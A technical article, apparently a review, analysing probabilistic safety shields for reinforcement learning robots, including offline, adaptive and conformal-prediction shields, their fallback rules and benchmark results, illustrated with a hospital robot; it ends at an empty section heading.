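The robot is next to a person and can edge past (A), wait (B) or reverse (C). Failure means contact on the next step, and all later steps are safe. In this example, δ = 0.01 for each transition, θ = 0.05, and each interval is centred on the observed frequency.

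| Action | Failures in trials | Observed frequency | Half-width η | Worst-case risk | Best-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, edge past | 2 in 200 | 0.010 | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0 |
| B, wait | 12 in 600 | 0.020 | 0.066 | 0.086 | 0 |
| C, reverse | 0 in 20 | 0 | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0 |

A robust shield blocks all three actions, although their observed failure rates are all well below the threshold. The fallback then picks B, which has the highest observed failure rate of the three. A's rate is half as high, and C may be harmless. The fallback picks B because B is the waiting action, and the earlier controller waited far more often than it did anything else, so B has the most data.

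Choosing B is defensible because it has the lowest upper limit on risk, and two failures in 200 trials are too few to show that A is safer. Choosing by observed frequency would favour C based on only 20 trials. But the fallback partly ranks actions by how often they were tried, so in an offline setting it keeps favouring the actions the earlier controller chose most. Since no new data arrive, the robot cannot learn whether reversing would have been better.

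With κ = 0.01, the fallback permits risks up to 0.096, so the robot may only wait. With κ = 0.05, the limit is 0.136 and the robot may also edge past. Reversing would require a κ of about 0.28. The gaps between the actions' risks come almost entirely from the half-widths, so κ mostly determines how much less evidence an action can have than the best-measured one and still be permitted.

The rule is weakest where there are no data. If the robot has no record of a state and every action there might lead straight to a collision, the worst-case risk of every action is practically 1. The actions all tie, so the fallback permits all of them whatever the value of κ.

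An optimistic shield, which computes risk with the best model in the uncertainty set, would allow all three actions, since every interval includes risks close to zero. The robust shield allows none of them, so the data don't settle whether any action meets the threshold. The optimistic shield would block A only if there were at least 34 failures in the 200 trials. Suilen and colleagues use optimistic calculations to decide where to collect data, then pessimistic ones to choose the final policy. An offline learner can't collect data, but its designer could still compare the two calculations.

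More data would eventually let A pass. At a failure rate of 0.01, the half-width must shrink to 0.04, which takes

n = ln(200) / (2 × 0.04²) ≈ 1,656 trials,

more than eight times as many as the log contains. B would need about 2,944 trials at its present rate, and C about 1,060 without a single failure.

### A looser bound than the data require

A tighter confidence interval could also keep the set of allowed actions from being empty in this example. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same half-width for an action that fails 1% of the time as for one that fails half the time, although the frequency of a rare event varies much less. The Clopper-Pearson interval instead uses the exact binomial distribution of the number of failures. At the same δ, its upper limits are about 0.046 for A, 0.040 for B and 0.233 for C. A and B are both below the threshold of 0.05, so the shield doesn't need the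 fallback.

Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that tighter intervals may exist but say they chose Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity. Kueffner and colleagues call it overly conservative. Their own methods, designed for data that keep arriving, needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best. They also warn that an ordinary interval loses its guarantee if one keeps recomputing it and stops when the result looks good. A shield computed once from a fixed log avoids that problem, so an exact interval would be an easy improvement. It would help less with a large model, where each transition gets a much smaller share of the permitted error, and it would help little with an action tried only 20 times.

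### Improving a policy behind the shield

The shield restricts a method called safe policy improvement, which uses the log to learn a policy that should perform nearly as well as the baseline or better. "Safe" here refers to total reward, not to accidents. Galesloot and colleagues mainly use a version called SPIBB, from *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017). If the log records an action at most N∧ times in a state, SPIBB keeps the baseline's probability of taking that action there. It gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated reward among those recorded more than N∧ times.

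In the original experiments, only the SPIBB algorithms remained safe in the worst 1% of runs when the baseline was already very good. When the baseline was bad, they were too conservative on small datasets but caught up on larger ones.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than the name suggests. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (2023) gives the possible loss relative to the baseline as

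ζ = (4·Vmax / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · ln( 2·|S|·|A|·2^|S| / δ ) ) − (estimated gain over the baseline),

where Vmax is the largest possible total reward, γ is the discount on future rewards, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Take one of the small benchmarks in the shielding paper, with 50 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and N∧ = 3, and set δ = 0.1. The first term is then about 428 times Vmax. Two policies can't differ by more than twice Vmax, so the bound says nothing. Bringing the first term down to Vmax would take an N∧ of about 550,000. Whatever protection SPIBB gives at N∧ = 3 has to be shown by experiment.

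The shielded version first corrects the baseline by setting the probability of every blocked action to zero and dividing the removed probability equally among the permitted actions. It then runs SPIBB with the corrected baseline and never moves probability back to a blocked action.

In the three-action example, we estimate from the log that the earlier controller edged past 24% of the time, waited 73% and reversed 2%. With κ = 0.01, the shielded robot always waits. With κ = 0.05, the correction splits the 2% for reversing between edging past and waiting. Both of these actions have far more than N∧ trials, so SPIBB then puts all the probability on whichever earns more reward, which is probably edging past. The learner uses the whole margin if doing so increases its reward, so κ should be no larger than the extra risk the designer would accept every time.

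In a state that never appears in the log, the learner estimates the baseline as a uniform choice among all actions. If the fallback allows every action in such a state, the shielded robot acts at random.

### Four benchmarks

Galesloot and colleagues tested shielded and unshielded versions of SPIBB and of DUIPI, a method that lowers an action's estimated value when the estimate is uncertain. They ran each experiment 1,000 times, each time collecting a log with the baseline policy, learning a new policy from it and evaluating that policy on the true model. The baselines mixed a simple heuristic with random actions in equal parts, except in Wet Chicken, where 95% of the mixture was random.

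| Benchmark | Task | States | θ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | reach a goal and avoid five traps | 50 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Wet Chicken | paddle close to a waterfall without going over | 26 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Frozen Lake | cross slippery ice with holes | 64 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Pacman | cross a maze with two randomly moving ghosts | 117,649 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The paper is inconsistent about two of these settings. An appendix lists κ as 0.5 for Wet Chicken, which would allow almost any action in the fallback, and one passage lists 100 states for the random MDPs.

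On small datasets, the shielded methods did better than the unshielded ones, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs (the mean of the worst ten), with generally larger gains in the worst runs. With enough data, both performed similarly, so the shield didn't prevent near-optimal policies in these tasks. The clearest result came from Pacman, where the worst 1% of shielded runs scored higher than the average unshielded run at every dataset size.

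The evidence on safety is less direct, because the researchers infer safety from rewards. They reason that a policy with a negative total reward must have some chance of reaching an unsafe state. But a positive total doesn't show that a policy is safe, since rewards at the goal can outweigh occasional accidents. Average rewards for the shielded methods stayed above zero in three benchmarks and started slightly below zero in the random MDPs. The researchers had the true models and could have computed each policy's probability of a violation, but they report only rewards.

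In Frozen Lake, the shielded methods almost never produced a policy with a negative reward. But on small datasets, they produced policies that avoided the holes and never reached the goal. A hospital robot with such a policy would stay out of people's way but never make a delivery. The policy violates the formal requirement, which includes reaching the goal, even though each of its actions may have left the goal reachable.

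More data sometimes made the shielded baseline worse. Galesloot and colleagues explain that more data narrows the intervals, so more actions pass a fixed threshold and a partly random baseline takes riskier ones. The same happens in the three-action example. With ten times as many trials and the same failure rates, A and B both pass, whereas with the smaller log and κ = 0.01 the shield allowed only B. A shield in its fallback can therefore be stricter than one with enough evidence to apply its threshold.

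Any of the benchmark results could include states where the shield used the fallback, most likely the results from small datasets. In the random MDPs, an action that might lead straight into a trap needs about 120 recorded trials before its half-width falls to the threshold of 0.2, even if it never fails. In Pacman, the permitted error is divided among at least 470,596 transitions, because there are 117,649 states with four actions each. An action that might lead straight into a ghost therefore needs more than 80,000 trials in that state before its half-width falls to 0.01. Near the ghosts, the Pacman shield was probably choosing the least risky action most of the time instead of enforcing a 1% limit.

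The paper doesn't count these states or report results without them. Its largest gains come from small datasets, where the theorem's assumption is least likely to hold, so they may be due more to the fallback than to the guarantee. Comparing different values of κ, or testing a shield that permits every action when none passes, would help separate their effects. The later paper on adaptive shielding, which shares two authors with this one, records how often its shield uses the fallback.

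## A shield re-estimated while the agent learns

A shield that keeps collecting data can correct its estimates, unlike one computed once from a log. In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020), presented at the American Control Conference in 2021, Pranger, Bloem and colleagues built a self-correcting shield for traffic lights. A controller decides which direction gets the green light next, and the shield either passes the command on or changes it. While the lights run, a monitor updates the estimated transition probabilities. At regular intervals, the system computes a new shield from them and replaces the old one.

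### A shield without a threshold

At a single junction, the state consists of the numbers of cars waiting on the four roads, n, s, e and w, and the controller's latest command. The shield weighs the imbalance between the two directions against a fixed charge c for changing a command. It follows the policy with the lowest long-run average of

γ · |max(n, s) − max(e, w)| + (1 − γ) · c · (1 if the shield changes the command, otherwise 0).

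The experiments use γ = 0.5 and a charge of 5, 7 or 9.

This shield always has an action to choose, because every state in the model has at least one action and some action always has the lowest average cost. It doesn't require actions to meet a threshold, but it also sets no limit on the harm an action may do. For the hospital robot, this kind of shield would assign a cost to each collision and each intervention. It would let a dangerous command through whenever stopping such commands had a higher average cost than the collisions they caused.

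A poor model makes this shield passive rather than leaving it with no allowed actions. To keep the model finite, Pranger and colleagues cap the length of each queue, at first at three cars. The model then counts thirty waiting cars as three, so the imbalance it computes never exceeds 3. At the higher penalties for intervening, the predicted benefit was too small to justify stepping in. At each update the system raised the caps to the longest queues it had observed, and after several updates the shield began to intervene.

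In the first simulation, one road's share of the arriving cars jumped to 65% after 500 seconds, and long queues built up under a controller with fixed 20-second phases. All the shields cut the total waiting time by orders of magnitude and eventually performed equally well. Shields at six junctions in a simulated part of Helsinki had a similar effect after the researchers blocked a section of highway. Shields can be replaced often because the model treats the controller as random. With queues capped at nine cars, a new shield takes 0.16 seconds to compute, compared with 632 seconds for an earlier method that treats the controller as an opponent.

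Waiting times are easier to learn than accident rates, because every second provides data about them. To follow changes in traffic, Pranger and colleagues multiply the old counts by a factor λ below 1 before adding each new observation. They mostly use λ = 0.3, so the latest observation soon has 70% of the total weight. If the hospital robot estimated collision risk this way, its estimate would jump to at least 0.7 after a collision and drop to about 0.02 after three waits without one. A shield against rare accidents therefore needs to give old observations much more weight.

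### Learning the model, the shield and the policy together

The actions that a shield permits also determine what data a learning agent gets. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) describes an early loop in which an agent explores, learns an MDP from the recorded runs, builds a shield from it and explores again. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt and colleagues, August 2026) examines the conflict between safety and data collection in more detail. As with the offline shield, the designer supplies the possible next states but not their probabilities. The agent also has no simulator to practise in, so accidents during training are real.

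The goal is a final policy that meets the safety threshold and earns a high reward, with few violations during training. These aims conflict because an agent that takes no risks may never discover a faster or safer route. Other methods, such as the one in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), first collect samples, then build one robust shield and train the agent behind it. Without a simulator, however, the sampling could cause the accidents that the shield is meant to prevent.

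The loop of Brorholt and colleagues starts with an empty table of transition counts. Every 1,000 episodes, it estimates the transition probabilities from the table and computes a new shield. In between, the agent learns by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the total reward from each action in each state. On 95% of steps, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate among those the shield permits. On the other 5%, it picks at random from all actions, including those the shield blocks. After each step, it updates the reward estimate and the counts.

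The shield looks h = 100 steps ahead and uses a threshold θ of 0.05. Its fallback is the same as the offline shield's, here with a margin κ of 0.01. Brorholt and colleagues record how often the shield uses this fallback, which directly measures how often no action meets the threshold.

### Three ways to turn counts into probabilities

The simplest estimator gives a single probability for each transition. Like the offline shield, it starts with imaginary observations, which can make an untried action look very dangerous. If the robot starts with ten imaginary collisions and ten imaginary safe passes, the estimated risk of passing is 50%. After 100 real passes without a collision, it is still 10/120, or about 8%.

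The second estimator uses Hoeffding intervals, as the offline shield does. Their guarantee is weaker here because the loop keeps recalculating them and because the number of trials depends on earlier results. If an action fails early, the shield may block it, and the agent then tries it less often. Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, instead use a dedicated design language and theorem proving to obtain guarantees for adaptive shields.

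The third estimator, the default in these experiments, uses linearly updating intervals. Suilen and colleagues adapted it from Bayesian statistics for learning MDPs. Each transition starts with an interval and with two strengths, here 5 and 10, which say how many trials the interval should count for. After N new trials, k of which led to the next state in question, each end of the interval moves according to

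new end = (m · old end + k) / (m + N),

where m is one of the two strengths. If the observed frequencies fit the current intervals for that action, m is the larger strength, so the old interval keeps more of its influence. If they contradict the intervals, m is the smaller strength and the estimate moves faster towards the data.

Suppose the robot's interval for a collision while waiting runs from 0.10 to 0.30, and it then collides once in 20 waits. The observed frequency of 0.05 is below the interval, so the estimator uses m = 5 and the new interval runs from 0.06 to 0.10. With m = 10, it would have run from 0.067 to 0.133. The estimator updates the interval without raising an alarm that the data contradicted it.

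Suilen and colleagues write that a contradiction can also widen an interval. Under their printed formula, the collision interval above can't widen this way, because with only two possible outcomes both ends always use the same strength. It can widen if each end is checked separately against the frequency of its own transition, which may be what they intended.

Each trial adds one to both strengths. After 1,000 trials they are 1,005 and 1,010, so data that contradict the interval have hardly more effect than data that fit it. Suilen and colleagues therefore cap the strengths for environments that may change. They tested this by swapping the transition probabilities partway through learning a 30-state chain. Only the linearly updating intervals led to the best policy both before and after the change, and lower caps made them adapt faster.

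These intervals need far less data than Hoeffding's. In the earlier example, waiting led to 12 failures in 600 trials, which gave a Hoeffding upper limit of 0.086. The linearly updating estimator, starting from an interval of nearly 0 to 1, gives an upper limit of 0.036, so waiting would pass the threshold.

But the intervals come with no guarantee, and with a lot of data they become too narrow. Their width shrinks roughly as 1/N, while sampling error shrinks only as 1/√N. For a transition with a true probability of 0.6, the interval is about 0.001 wide after 10,000 trials, but the observed frequency is typically off by about 0.005, so the interval contains the true value only about 8% of the time. All three estimators converge to the true probabilities if the agent keeps trying every action, so the errors do become small. Even so, a robust shield built on these intervals does not protect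 against every model consistent with the data.

### Starting with no data

With either kind of interval, the shield can be robust or optimistic. At the start of training, an optimistic shield classifies almost every action as safe because no evidence yet shows otherwise, so it mostly uses the threshold test. A robust shield classifies almost every action as unsafe and mostly uses the fallback until the first update at 1,000 episodes. The shield with single estimates also mostly uses the fallback during this period.

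Brorholt and colleagues describe the initial shield as the most conservative one. Its risk estimates are the most conservative, but the shield may not restrict the agent much, because if the agent has tried no actions in a state and any of them could lead to harm, the fallback permits them all. How often the shield uses the fallback doesn't show whether it permitted one action or all of them.

This may help explain why rewards fell in three of the five environments when the first updated shield took over. By then the shield had enough data to distinguish between actions, and it no longer permitted some that the agent had learned to rely on. Brorholt and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent being, in effect, in a different environment. Rewards recovered as the policy adapted.

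### Five environments

The researchers tested 21 configurations, repeating each 100 times. For comparison, they also trained one agent without a shield, which lost reward for violations, and another behind a shield computed from the true model. The table shows the results for the default robust shield with linearly updating intervals. The last column gives the probability, computed from the true model, that the final policy produces an unsafe episode.

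| Environment | States | Task | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | keep a vertical distance from a plane that changes altitude at random | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | 400 | get around a predator to reach a goal | 5.27 | 4.4% |
| Sinkholes | 400 | reach goals while avoiding holes | 57.05 | 3.7% |
| Crossroads | 202 | choose between a safe road and a more rewarding, dangerous one | 5.12 | 0.0% |
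| Gravity | 2,000 | visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing | 8.27 | 4.0% |

The shield made the greatest difference in crossroads and gravity. Without it, the final policies were unsafe in 40.1% and 99.2% of episodes, despite the penalties during training. In most environments, the agent committed about as many violations during training with the adaptive shield as with the shield that used the true model.

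The adaptive shield's incomplete model also reduced the agent's reward. In the gravity environment, an agent using a shield with the true model earned a reward of 19.86, and 4.5% of its episodes were unsafe. With the adaptive shield, the agent was about as safe but earned less than half as much, because the shield kept it away from checkpoints that a shield with a more accurate model would have let it visit.

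After one or two updates, the shield applied the threshold test most of the time in every environment except aircraft, though Hoeffding intervals sometimes stayed too wide for this. More data mostly solved the problem of empty sets, at least along the routes the agent used. The model's average error fell sharply at the first update and then changed little, because the agent kept to parts of the environment it had already visited. Brorholt and colleagues don't consider this a failure, because exact estimates for rarely visited places would require the agent to go there, and some of those places are dangerous.

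### Held to a familiar route

In the aircraft task, the shield used its fallback for much longer. The other plane moves at random, so the agent needs more data to predict it than to learn where a hole is. The final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% threshold. This is consistent with the shield's rule, because the fallback puts no upper limit on risk.

Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first finds an imperfect route and keeps collecting data about that route by following it. As in the offline example, the fallback favours the actions with the most data, so the shield keeps the agent on this route even if another one is safer.

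This effect can be strong. Suppose a robot has tried a familiar action 2,000 times and it fails 8% of the time, while an alternative fails only 3% of the time but has been tried just 100 times. With linearly updating intervals, the upper limit on the failure probability is 0.085 for the familiar action and 0.118 for the alternative. Neither meets the threshold, and with κ = 0.01 the fallback permits only the familiar action. The robot would have to try the alternative about 50 more times before the fallback permitted it too. With three actions and 5% random exploration, that would take about 3,000 more visits to that state.

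The robust shield was therefore not always the safest choice. In the aircraft task, an optimistic shield was safer because it let the agent try the alternative until failures raised its estimated risk. However, an optimistic shield blocks a dangerous action only after the agent has experienced some harm.

A shield that uses single estimates instead of intervals can also be too conservative. In a run of 10,000 episodes in the antlion environment, the agent with this kind of shield almost never left the area around its starting point, while agents behind robust shields with either kind of interval found narrow paths to the goal. The agent probably stayed near its start because the imaginary observations give an unvisited state a substantial chance of a slip towards the predator, and no real observations correct that estimate as long as the agent stays away.

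### Why random exploration ignores the shield

An agent that takes only permitted actions never collects evidence about the blocked ones. Brorholt and colleagues found that training could fail for this reason, so they let the agent take any action on a random 5% of steps.

When they restricted random exploration to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had found one acceptable route. In some environments that route was good enough, and restricting exploration made no significant difference to the reward. In antlion and gravity, the restriction kept the agent from finding more promising routes. Suilen and colleagues also note that collecting data with a cautious policy can slow the search for the best one. Their own optimistic exploration assumes the learner can sample the environment freely.

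The hospital robot has no such freedom. Suppose it stands next to a patient and one of its three actions would certainly cause a collision. The shield may detect this from the list of possible next states alone and block the action. Random exploration would still choose it at one decision in sixty on average, and a threshold of 5% offers no protection when that happens. Over 100 decisions in this situation, the probability of at least one collision would be about 81%, even though the shield was correct every time.

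Taking some of that risk teaches the agent little. If an action's risk exceeds θ even under the most favourable model consistent with the data, trying it again is unlikely to show that it is safe. The designer could exclude such actions and let the agent explore only those that fail the robust test but pass the optimistic one. Similarly, Brorholt and colleagues suggest that future work could steer random exploration towards states and actions with little data.

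### How often to update the shield

More frequent updates did not reliably help. With an update every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000, the share of unsafe episodes in the aircraft task rose from 8.3% to 12.9%. In the antlion task, the reward fell from 5.27 to −10.74 and the unsafe share roughly doubled. Results in the gravity task were mixed, with no unsafe episodes but a drop in reward from 8.27 to −2.32. In the sinkholes task, the reward rose from 57.05 to 78.71, but the unsafe share also rose.

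One possible explanation is that an early update ends the initial period, when the fallback may permit nearly everything, before the agent has seen much of the environment. The new shield would then favour the routes the agent happened to try first. Waiting longer also has a drawback. With updates every 2,000 episodes, gravity's reward rose to 12.92, but 8.2% of its episodes were unsafe. Brorholt and colleagues conclude that no single interval is best across the environments.

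### How far the shield looks ahead

The horizon had a large effect in crossroads and gravity.

| Horizon | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 75 | 13.55 | 6.9% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% | 5.12 | 0.0% |

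In crossroads, the agent chooses a road at the start and then follows it for 100 steps. With a horizon of up to 75 steps, the agent still takes the dangerous road, with the same result as without a shield. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, it takes the safe road. The shield has to act at the junction because the agent cannot switch roads later. If the shield detects the danger only after the junction, its allowed set may become empty, and the fallback can only let the agent continue. A longer horizon prevents the empty set here by ruling out the dangerous road at the junction.

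In gravity, each increase in the horizon made the policy safer and less rewarding. A longer horizon reveals more of the real danger, but a robust shield also assumes unfavourable probabilities at every additional step. At 200 steps, the agent earned almost nothing, and much of its caution may have come from uncertainty in the model. The results at 100 steps also suggest this, since the shield with the true model allowed more than twice the reward at a similar level of safety.

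The horizon mattered much less in the other environments. Aircraft episodes last only 20 steps, so looking further ahead made no difference, and in antlion and sinkholes the unsafe share stayed between about 3% and 5% at every horizon tested. A designer can't choose a good horizon without knowing how long a bad decision takes to cause harm.

Brorholt and colleagues kept the threshold fixed in all these experiments. They suggest that a shield could instead start out optimistic, to encourage exploration, and gradually tighten its safety requirement as the model improves.

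## Thresholds and safety margins that change during operation

Some designers let the strictness of the test itself change while the robot works. They usually call such a shield adaptive, but the word covers several kinds of change. In general terms, an action passes if

estimated risk + margin for error ≤ θ.

Suppose waiting next to a person has an estimated risk of 0.03 and a margin of 0.03. The total is 0.06, so the action fails against a threshold θ of 0.05. It would pass if new data lowered the estimate to 0.02, as can happen when a shield re-estimates its transition model, or if the model had predicted well enough lately to justify a margin of 0.02. Neither change alters the requirement that the robot keep its risk at or below 0.05. Raising θ to 0.06 would also let the action through, but only by accepting more risk, as iterative weakening does in the Pac-Man shield. Shrinking the margin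 without good evidence is dangerous too, because the robot may no longer meet the requirement even though θ is unchanged.

### A shield that counts safe neighbours

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) describes a shield called ADVICE for an agent that starts with no model of its surroundings. The designer supplies no probabilities or list of possible next states. The agent drives without a shield for its first 1,000 episodes, while ADVICE records each state and the action taken there. It labels a state-action pair unsafe if the next state ended the episode in failure, such as a collision, and safe if the next state completed part of the task or the pair came first in its episode. It leaves all other pairs out of the training data.

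These labels reflect only what happens one step after an action. If a hospital robot takes a corner too fast and hits a trolley three steps later, ADVICE labels the last steering command unsafe, but not the earlier decision to speed up. A robot that can't stop immediately may need an earlier warning.

A neural network then compresses each labelled pair into a short list of numbers. It is trained to place pairs with the same label close together and pairs with different labels far apart. To judge a new action, ADVICE compresses it too and finds the five nearest stored pairs. The action passes if at least K of them are safe, with K = 4 by default. If the agent's choice fails, ADVICE tests a grid of alternatives and takes the passing one with the highest expected reward.

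If no alternative passes, ADVICE lets the agent's original action go ahead. Bethell and colleagues argue that when no action is predicted to be safe, the best option is the one with the highest expected reward. But the shield has already counted each alternative's safe neighbours, so it could instead choose the one with the most. Another option, described in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022), is to switch to a default policy when every action is unsafe.

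A stricter threshold can be more dangerous if the shield keeps the original action when no action passes. Suppose the robot's choice has one safe neighbour out of five and the best alternative has four. If ADVICE requires four safe neighbours (K = 4), it switches to the alternative. If it requires five (K = 5), neither action passes, so the robot carries out its original choice.

### How accidents move the threshold

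ADVICE adjusts K after every episode by comparing recent violations with the longer record. Let r be the share of the last 3 episodes that ended in a violation, d the share of the last 25, and s = √(d(1 − d)). K rises by one if r > d + s and falls by one if r < d − s, but stays between 3 and 5. An action may have up to two unsafe neighbours when K = 3, but none are allowed when K = 5. Raising K therefore lowers the accepted level of risk, although the share of stored neighbours that are unsafe is not a calibrated probability of collision.

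The rule raises K quickly when a crash follows a run of episodes without one. One crash in 25 episodes gives d = 0.04 and s ≈ 0.20, so the upper limit is about 0.24, below r = 0.33. The crash stays in the three-episode window for two more episodes, long enough to raise K from 3 to 5. With two crashes in the last 25 episodes, the upper limit is 0.35, and a single recent crash has no effect. Once half the episodes end in a crash, the upper limit reaches 1, and K can't rise at all.

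The rule for loosening is even odder. The lower limit d − s is negative whenever d is between 0 and 0.5, so under the printed rule K can fall only if more than half of the last 25 episodes ended in a violation. In one of the paper's examples, K falls when the recent rate equals the lower limit, which suggests that the program also lowers K on a tie. K would then fall after 25 clean episodes, which makes sense, but also when an agent that has been crashing in most of its episodes completes three without a crash. Because the rule compares an agent with its own past, it doesn't enforce any particular accident rate.

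Bethell and colleagues tested ADVICE in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, where a car with distance sensors had to reach goals, press buttons or drive in circles among obstacles. They report that ADVICE had about 50% fewer violations than existing methods and reached a similar number of goals. The main comparison covers episodes 1,000 to 2,000, after the unshielded phase. Activating the shield earlier avoids some crashes in that phase but leaves less data to train the shield, and the agent then crashes more often once the shield is active. A shield trained on randomly placed obstacles also cut violations by over 50% in a related task with fixed obstacles.

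One of the comparison methods, a shield that stores fatal actions in a table, never intervened. With about 32 sensor readings, the agent never returned to a state close enough to a stored one.

Adjusting K seems to have contributed little. The researchers varied the lengths of both windows in runs of 1,000 episodes. With windows of 2 and 10 episodes, K changed about 116 times and the agent committed about 50 violations. With windows of 4 and 10, K changed about twice, staying at its most lenient value almost throughout, and the agent committed about 55 violations. The spread between runs was 6 to 10 violations, so this difference could be due to chance. In a separate test, however, higher initial values of K led to fewer violations and fewer goals reached. ADVICE's advantage over other methods therefore probably comes from its classifier.

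Bethell and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability of misclassifying an action. The bound falls exponentially as the gap between safe and unsafe pairs grows. The proof assumes that a new pair is separated from the wrong group by the same gap as the stored pairs, which may not hold in an unfamiliar situation. Heck and colleagues list ADVICE among adaptive approaches that could be provably safe when combined with their own shield, if there were formal guarantees on model accuracy.

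### Inferring friction and mass from recent movements

A hospital robot brakes differently on a wet floor or under a heavy load, and may have no sensor for either. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) built a shield for such cases in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*. Properties such as friction, mass and gravity change from one episode to the next, and the robot has to infer their effects from its own movements.

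It does this with a function encoder, which predicts the next state as a weighted sum of basis functions:

predicted next state = b₁ · g₁(s, a) + … + bₖ · gₖ(s, a).

The basis functions g are neural networks trained beforehand on 1,000 episodes with varied dynamics. During the run, they stay fixed while the encoder computes the coefficients b from recent transitions by least squares.

Suppose two basis functions predict how far the robot rolls after braking. They give 0.1 and 0.3 metres at low speed, and 0.4 and 0.8 metres at high speed. The robot has just rolled 0.2 metres from low speed and 0.6 metres from high speed, so a coefficient of 0.5 on each function fits both stops exactly. At medium speed, where the basis functions give 0.2 and 0.5 metres, the encoder predicts 0.35 metres. On a wetter floor, the next few stops would produce different coefficients without retraining.

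The coefficients change the risk estimate, and the robot's policy also receives them as input. In tests on unfamiliar dynamics, the encoder predicted the next state about as accurately as models given the true hidden parameters.

### Turning past errors into a margin

Even a good prediction can be wrong by a few centimetres, so the shield adds a margin based on earlier errors. Conformal prediction is a general method for doing this. Take n past prediction errors, sort them, and let the margin Γ be the q-th smallest, where

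q = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The next error is then at most Γ with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds for any model and any error distribution, provided the errors are exchangeable, meaning every order of the old and new errors is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 errors, so it is among the q smallest with probability at least q/(n + 1).

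Kwon and colleagues set α to 0.02. With 200 past errors, 201 × 0.98 = 196.98, which rounds up to 197, so the margin is the 197th smallest error. With fewer than 49 past errors, the required rank is larger than the number of errors, and the method gives no finite margin.

For collision avoidance, the shield subtracts 2Γ from the predicted clearance, because both the robot's predicted position and the obstacle's may be off by Γ. If the robot must stay 30 centimetres from people and Γ is 8 centimetres, an action passes only if the predicted distance exceeds 46 centimetres. Changing Γ changes the margin for error, but not the required 30 centimetres or the target miss rate of 2%.

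A moving robot's errors aren't exchangeable, since each state depends on the last and the robot keeps entering new situations. Kwon and colleagues therefore use adaptive conformal prediction, which they take from Gibbs and Candès's *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). It replaces α in the formula for q with a working level αₜ and updates that level after every prediction:

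αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + β(α − missₜ).

Here missₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and β is a step size. With β = 0.005, a miss lowers the working level by 0.005 × 0.98 = 0.0049, which widens the margin. Each step without a miss raises the level by 0.0001, so 49 such steps cancel one miss.

Suppose the four largest of the 200 stored errors are 8, 9, 11 and 15 centimetres. If the stored errors stay the same, a run of misses has this effect:

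| Misses in a row | Working level | Rank used | Margin Γ | Distance an action must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0200 | 197 | 8 cm | 46 cm |
| 1 | 0.0151 | 198 | 9 cm | 48 cm |
| 2 | 0.0102 | 199 | 11 cm | 52 cm |
| 3 | 0.0053 | 200 | 15 cm | 60 cm |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 201 | unlimited | unlimited |

After four misses, the shield has no error large enough to serve as a margin, so uncertainty makes it reject every action, even if the nearest person is at the other end of the corridor.

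The update keeps the long-run miss rate close to α without assuming exchangeability. Over T updates, the working level changes by β times the difference between αT and the number of misses. The level can't drift far below 0, where the margin is unlimited and no miss is possible, or far above 1, where every prediction counts as a miss. If it starts at α = 0.02, the observed miss rate therefore differs from the target by at most (0.98 + β)/(βT). With β = 0.005, this bound is 0.197 after 1,000 steps and takes 19,700 steps to fall to 0.01. With β = 0.05, it is 0.021 after 1,000 steps, but a single miss then makes the margin unlimited for more than thirty steps.

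### When no sampled action passes

The shield of Kwon and colleagues lets the policy act freely when the robot is too far from any obstacle to reach it in one step. Otherwise, the shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts the result of each, and picks at random among the highest-scoring ones that pass. If none passes, it takes the sampled action with the highest safety score.

This fallback to the least risky action has two weaknesses. First, the shield may not have sampled a safe action that exists, particularly if the policy rarely chooses it. Second, the shield subtracts the same margin from every action's score, so the margin doesn't affect which action ranks highest. When repeated errors have widened the margin until no action passes, the shield ranks actions by the model's predictions alone, even though those predictions have just proved unreliable. In the offline shield,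 each action has its own margin, so the margins do affect the ranking.

Kwon and colleagues account for the empty set in their theorem. If a share e of steps has no passing action, the long-run rate of violations is at most

α + e(1 − α).

With α = 0.02, the bound is 2% if some action always passes, but 11.8% if no action passes on a tenth of the steps. The bound counts every fallback step as a violation, so the theorem gives no guarantee about the quality of the fallback. The theorem also assumes that the margin covers the next error with the intended probability at each step, whereas the adaptive update controls only how often this happens on average over time. The claim on the project page for an earlier version, *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding*, is "provable probabilistic safety". The later paper has the more cautious wording that prediction errors "connect with" bounds on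 the average violation rate.

The shield also has no margin for the first 100 steps of each episode, because it is still collecting errors. A robot that has just picked up an unusually heavy load would make its first moves without a margin, before it has any data on how the load affects its braking.

### Violation rates with and without the shield

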